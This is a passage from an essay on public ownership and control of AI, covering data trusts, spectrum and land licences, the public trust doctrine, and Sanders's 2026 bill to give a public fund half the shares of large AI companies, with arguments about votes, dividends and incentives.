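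The trust would also need to know whether a developer had used its data and nothing else. Chan and colleagues suggest hiding odd phrases in the data, each followed by a secret reply. A model trained on the data should give the reply when someone types the phrase. To show that no other data was used, the developer would hand over copies of the model saved during training. The trust would repeat a few stretches of the training to check that its data led from one copy to the next. The company that rented out the computers would then confirm that the released model matched the one the trust had inspected. The checks would be expensive, and nobody has proved that a developer couldn't fake the saved copies. If the developer ran the model on its own computers and showed nobody the final version, the trust could do little to check it.

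A more basic problem is that developers already have the text. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic says it had to collect essentially all the text publicly available on the internet. Chan and colleagues think banning such copying outright is infeasible, so they look for ways to persuade or require developers to use the trust. A trust founded now would have little old web text that the largest companies lack, though it could offer them a licence that might protect them from lawsuits. It could withhold private archives and anything written from now on. A model trained on nothing written after 2026 would lack information about later events, but it might be no worse at designing a virus.

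Developers can also use models to write new training data. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that feedback written by a model had already improved on human feedback alone in one experiment, and that artificial text could provide a significant part of the benefit of human text early in training. They concluded that it might be best to set up a trust soon, while developers still depended on human writing. A follower of Steiner could argue that artificial text derives from human writing, so the original claims still apply to it. But a trust would find it very hard to trace a sentence back through several models to the people whose writing was used to train them.

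A left-libertarian would also have to decide whose data the trust could hold. Chan and colleagues suggest that a government might require technology companies to hand over their users' data. Users own the emails they wrote, so a self-owner could object to their transfer as much as to the original copying. The trust could ask living people to join, and could hold the writings of the dead on everyone's behalf. But under Vallentyne's liability rule, the trust could at most charge a developer for using Dickens's novels. Its power to refuse permission would have to come from living authors who had lent it their rights.

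## How public ownership becomes control: leases, licences and company shares

A trust that licensed the public's writings could set conditions on how developers used them, as American governments have long done with their airwaves, lakebeds and land. In 2026 a senator proposed that the public take half the shares in the large AI companies.

### Licences for the airwaves

Under the Communications Act of 1934, a broadcaster or phone company may use a radio frequency but not own it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) grants a licence for a limited term, and only if it finds that this would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Since 1994 it has auctioned many of these licences, so the public often gets money as well as some control.

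Licences have sometimes given the government considerable control. For decades the FCC required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present opposing views. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1969, partly because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, and the FCC dropped it in 1987. In 2008 the FCC auctioned a block of frequencies on the condition that the winner let customers use the phones and software of their choice. Verizon still paid $4.7 billion for most of the block, which suggests that companies will accept conditions on what they build with a public resource if they want it enough.

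No spectrum licence appears to have included a condition about the dangers of an AI model. In 2024 the FCC ruled that callers need consent to use AI-generated voices in robocalls, but it relied on a statute about telephone calls that also covers landlines. Spectrum licences would be a poor way to control most AI, because data centres send their traffic mainly through cables. A developer barred from using radio spectrum could still train its model and sell it to anyone with a wired connection.

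Data centres in orbit would depend on radio a little more. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and the FCC invited public comments in February. The start-up Starcloud and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin soon filed their own plans. The FCC normally asks such applicants about interference and space debris. Its public-interest test is broad enough that it might also ask what the satellites will compute. But SpaceX plans to send nearly all its data by laser, which needs no FCC licence, and to use radio mainly to track and command the satellites.

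Governments have a better legal tool in space that doesn't depend on ownership. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim any part of space but requires each one to authorise and continually supervise what its companies do there. The United States could therefore supervise a training run that an American company carried out in space.

### Lakebeds and federal land

In 1869 Illinois granted the Illinois Central Railroad more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, along the Chicago waterfront. The legislature repealed the grant four years later, but the railroad insisted it was final. In 1892 the Supreme Court ruled for the state by four votes to three. It held that Illinois owned the lakebed "in trust for the people of the State", who used the water for sailing, trade and fishing, and that the legislature could not give away control of a whole harbour. *Illinois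 Central* became the leading American case on the public trust doctrine.

The Court let states transfer small pieces of lakebed, such as for a wharf, if this didn't substantially impair the public's interest in the rest. This is close to Locke's condition of leaving enough and as good for others. The doctrine also protects the public from its own government, which matters if a legislature might sell a veto for quick revenue.

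California's Supreme Court extended the doctrine in 1983, in a case about Los Angeles's decades of diverting the streams that feed Mono Lake. The city had valid permits, but the court held that the state had a continuing duty to supervise the water and could reconsider what it had granted. A state that had let a data centre take cooling water from a river could presumably do the same. This is probably the best legal support for the premise that the public's claim survives after a company acquires a resource. But because the doctrine protects the lake, a court could cut off a developer's water if the lake were drying up, but would struggle to do so on the grounds that the developer's model might help someone make a virus. No court appears to have tried to use the doctrine that way.

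A government that leases out land can also set conditions on its use, and the United States has tried to use this power to address the dangers of AI itself. In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal sites for large AI data centres. Developers would pay the costs and bring new clean power. The order also told the agencies to require tenants to work with the government's AI Safety Institute to evaluate the models they trained or ran on the sites for serious risks, including risks to national security.

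President Trump revoked the order after six months, in July 2025, apparently before anyone had signed a lease under it, and continued to offer federal land without that condition. Cooperating with an evaluation is also much less than accepting a veto. A lease could require a tenant to switch off any model that fails, but a developer that disliked the clause could build on private land, as most already do.

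### Stopping a data centre without owning it

In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents became worried about their drinking water. The city didn't own the site that a developer wanted, but used its ordinary power to regulate land, which also lets a city keep a slaughterhouse away from a school. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to block new AI infrastructure across the country. The bill also relied on the government's authority to regulate, not on any claim that the public owned the land or the machines.

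Such bans are popular, often for reasons that have little to do with dangerous models. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Much of the local opposition concerns energy costs and the effects on the neighbourhood. People who oppose a data centre for those reasons would have no objection to the same model being trained in the next county.

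The federal government has also acted against a finished model. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that executive branch directives forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline abruptly in 2026. The government didn't need shares in Anthropic to do this. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see the episode as a warning about unpredictable officials, and would prefer a statute that gives the public a permanent stake in AI companies. Sanders based his next bill on their work.

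### Half of every large AI company

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies fed humanity's books, songs, code and conversations into their models without permission or payment. He calls this knowledge "a public resource far more valuable than oil" and concludes that the public should share in the resulting wealth. On June 18, 2026, he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate. The bill goes further than his article by declaring AI itself a public resource. That claim needs an argument, because something made using a public resource isn't necessarily public itself, as with a novel written in a public library.

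The bill would impose what Sanders calls a one-time tax of 50%, which companies would pay in newly issued stock. If a company has 100 million shares, it must create another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, which puts them in a fund. The existing shareholders keep their shares but own only half the company. If the company later issues 10 million shares to its employees, it owes the fund 10 million more. The fund's stake therefore can't fall below half as the company raises money, but the tax is not quite a one-time charge.

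A company would owe the tax once its annual receipts from AI passed $200 million. The bill counts receipts from data centres, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. Because the threshold depends on sales, a laboratory that trained a highly dangerous model but sold nothing would owe no shares, even though a maker of harmless warehouse robots might owe a half stake.

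Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and none could hold any financial interest in an AI company. One would represent labour and another would represent public safety or national security. Others would need experience in AI, privacy or managing large funds. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but this protection may be weak. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two federal boards who had similar protection while their lawsuits continued.

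The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), lists one sponsor and shows no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Roll Call judged in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

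The idea is more popular with the public than with Congress. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults in which 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. When the question mentioned Sanders, support fell to 64% overall, with 48% of Republicans still in favour. More people, 81%, thought the government should be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Congress could grant that power without requiring companies to transfer stock.

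### What the shares could block

The bill would give the fund half of every class of stock, including any special class with extra votes. A founder who controls a company through such shares would lose that control, and people whose job is to restrain the company might lose theirs too. For instance, Anthropic created a special class of shares so that trustees without a financial stake could choose some of its directors. The bill would apparently give the commissioners half of that class as well.

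With half the shareholder votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority. But shareholders don't usually vote on whether to train or release a model. They elect directors, who appoint the managers who make those decisions. So the public could veto a training run only through the board, and only if the board required managers to get its approval first.

Sanders writes of "equal representation" on each board, but the bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which could be more than half because many small shareholders never vote. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the company's profits, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so. These goals can conflict, so one director could vote against a model they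 thought was too dangerous while another voted for it because they thought it would help workers or keep the company solvent, and both would be meeting their legal duties.

Owning half of every large developer would have one advantage for safety. AI companies may take risks because they fear that a rival will overtake them, but a fund that owned half of two rivals would gain little when one overtook the other. It could tell them both to slow down. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave in their market. If the commission told three developers to delay their next models by six months, their lawyers would surely argue that it had broken this rule.

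The American Action Forum makes the opposite complaint, that the ban on coordination may be unenforceable because every public director would have the same goals. A strict reading would prevent the commission from arranging a joint pause, while a loose one would let a single government body steer a whole industry. Congress could make an exception for safety, and people who support the bill mainly because AI is dangerous should probably want one.

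### Where a thousand dollars would come from

Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, and that an annual payout of 5% could give every American more than $1,000. That payout would total $350 billion, or about $1,020 each for about 343 million people. This assumes that Congress spends all of it on direct payments, but the bill also allows spending on things like health care and housing.

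The valuation is more doubtful. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* puts half of the seven largest AI companies at around $2.5 trillion, which would pay about $364 a person. The companies would also have to produce the cash, because the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, though he admitted that many AI companies aren't profitable yet. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, so for the fund to get $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, nearly as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. If the companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, each American would get about $200.

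In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) argues that AI companies don't typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise revenue, which would reduce its stake. If the fund sold 5% of its holding each year, its half of each company would fall to about 30% in ten years. It would probably still be the largest shareholder, but it could no longer block a vote by itself. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think a fund that large could sell shares regularly without losing influence, which may be true for a few years, but in the long run the public would have to choose between receiving payments and keeping its veto.

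Avi-Yonah, a tax lawyer, cares more about the veto. He wants the government to have a "golden share", which carries special control rights. Britain used golden shares to keep a say over utilities it had privatised, and the US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. A golden share in an AI company could let the government block the release of a model that had failed certain tests. The public would get no money from the share, and the argument for it would not depend on who owns works such as *Middlemarch*.

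### Plans that pay people and give them no say

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a different fund in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a portion of both. Altman valued US companies at about $50 trillion and privately held land, excluding buildings, at $30 trillion. At those values, the tax would have raised about $2 trillion a year, or $8,000 for each of 250 million adults.

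Altman's land tax is much like Henry George's, and so is his argument for it, that land gains value from the work society does around it. But the plan would give the public very little control over AI. A person with a few hundred dollars' worth of shares couldn't stop a training run, and people short of money would probably sell their shares.

OpenAI's 2026 plan for a "public wealth fund" would likewise give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. Roll Call reports that Sanders wants to go further than Altman and give the public "the ability to stand up and say no". The Trump administration has discussed a third version, in which AI companies would voluntarily hand over shares and the returns might pay dividends to every household, according to Fortune (2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect such deals to produce shares without votes, or just a promise of revenue. The government's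 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel suggests that their concern is justified. When the government acquired the stake in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

Sanders compares his fund to Alaska's and Norway's. Alaska's fund is the closest thing in America to a left-libertarian payment scheme. The state owns most of its oil land, saves part of the royalties, and sends every resident an equal cheque, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Norway's fund is worth over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Norway spends some of the returns through the government budget instead of sending cheques to its citizens.

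Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out a weakness in the comparison, which Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Those funds came from resources that governments already owned or controlled. Alaska leased land to the oil companies rather than taking a half share in them, and the leases gave it both royalties and a say over the drilling. The fund that pays the cheques invests in thousands of companies and controls hardly any of them. If the United States followed Alaska's example with AI, it would charge rent for federal land and frequencies, put conditions in the leases, and invest the rent in something else. Estimates for a typical data centre suggest that the rent would be tiny beside $7 trillion.

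### Why half, why Americans, and why votes

Left-libertarian premises don't lead to the bill's 50% figure. An equal-share payment depends on the value of the resources a company uses, so a developer that trains on nearly everything humanity has written should owe more than one that trains on a small private archive. Under the bill, both owe half. A chipmaker that uses no writings in its products also owes half, while a developer with sales of $199 million owes nothing. Williams would probably consider half too little for a large developer, because he thinks most of a model's value comes from its training materials. Others, who credit engineers and computers with most of the value, would think half far too much.

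The figure makes more sense as a way to get control. Half is the smallest holding that can block any majority vote without help from other shareholders. A fund with 10% would still give Americans billions of dollars a year, but private shareholders could always outvote it. The bill's drafters seem to have wanted a veto and set the tax rate to get one.

The restriction to Americans is harder to defend. The bill says AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth must benefit humanity, but it gives the money and the votes to one country. Vallentyne and Steiner would want to share the money among all eight billion people, who would each get about $44 from $350 billion. A supporter could answer that Congress can tax only companies within its reach and that other countries are free to pass similar laws. France might be able to do this, but a similar law would raise no money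 in Laos because it has no large AI company to tax.

The premise about humanity's knowledge is also a much better argument for paying the public than for giving it votes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that public ownership would partly compensate people for the labour and data that companies took. A liability rule provides compensation, and a developer that had paid it in full would not owe anyone a seat on its board. Sanders argues for votes mainly on the separate ground that a few billionaires shouldn't decide the future of humanity by themselves. This is an argument about democracy, much like Furendal's, and it would apply even if the companies had written all their training data themselves.

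One way to turn a claim for payment into votes is to accept voting shares from a company that can't pay its debts in cash, as creditors sometimes do. If developers owed the public trillions of dollars for past use of its writings, few could pay, and the public might reasonably accept stock instead. Governments have collected taxes in kind before. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds of Chesapeake Bay. But a company that found the cash could insist on paying with it and keep its votes, whereas the bill accepts only stock.

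Right-libertarians reject the whole scheme. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that it would violate the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would reply that it is a tax, like the oyster-shell tax. A left-libertarian might say that the public can't steal what it already owns, but that works only if the public already owned half of each company, which nobody has shown. Verizon couldn't claim that the conditions on its frequencies were a taking, because it accepted them before it paid. The public would have had a stronger claim if it had set terms for its data and land before the companies were worth trillions.

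### Whether the public would come to need the profits

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) share the bill's aims but think it would backfire. They argue that public ownership would give the government a reason to weaken regulation, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI whether or not it suited them. If Nvidia's value doubled, the public's stake would double in value too, so they expect the fund's managers to promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

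If the commission delays a dangerous model and AI shares fall by 20%, the annual payment falls from $1,020 to $816, and a family of four loses over $800. The family will notice the missing money but will never know whether the delay prevented a disaster. A politician could easily campaign on a promise to release the model and restore the payment. After Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend by about half in 2016, his successor won the next election on a promise to restore it.

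Sanders and Schneier give the example of Norway, where they say dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the fund's shares, because the Norwegian state also taxes oil heavily and directly owns two thirds of Equinor, the country's largest oil company. A decision from November 2025 fits their argument better. Norway's parliament suspended the rules that made the fund drop companies on ethical grounds, because the government feared that the fund would otherwise have to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

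The danger is greater for a fund that owns only AI shares. Alaska's fund can keep paying its dividend when one industry does badly because it has spread its investments widely. Sanders's fund could also do this by selling most of its AI shares and buying others, but it would lose the votes attached to the shares it sold. Keeping more of them would preserve more of the public's power over AI but leave its income more dependent on AI doing well.

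Some critics also expect the government to rescue companies it part-owns. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have an incentive to make sure they never failed. The bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, but a later Congress could still bail them out with other money.

Supporters of the bill can reply that an owner with votes may refuse, even when refusing is expensive. The commissioners would own no AI shares, and the public's directors would be legally free to give up profit for safety. The companies' current owners have at least as much reason to want profits, and most of them have no duty to protect anyone else. Replacing half of them with a public body might therefore make boards more cautious, even if that body also had an interest in profits. Avi-Yonah says politicians might not want the shares because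 voters may blame the government if AI seriously harms the public. That risk would also make politicians careful once the government held the shares.

Taxes can also make a government depend on an industry, even if it owns no shares in it. Sanders and Schneier would rather see a tax on data centres' energy use, such as the one Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed, but a treasury that relied on the tax would lose revenue whenever a data centre closed. American states came to depend on tobacco companies in a similar way. Under a 1998 settlement, cigarette companies agreed to pay the states billions of dollars a year. When an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003, many of those states asked the judge to reduce it because they were afraid the company would stop paying them.

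Sanders and Schneier would leave it to regulation and publicly run models to steer AI. One such model is Apertus, which Swiss universities and public servants built. A good public model might push companies to be more open and to respect copyright. But it couldn't stop a company from releasing something dangerous, and Sanders and Schneier admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models.

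A fund could also separate the payment from the decision. Congress might pay every American a fixed $1,000 from general revenue and let the fund's income rise and fall, or give the votes to a body that never handles the money. A commissioner's vote to delay a model would then cost the Treasury something, but no family's payment would fall by $800 that year, though Congress would still have to account for the loss in its next budget.
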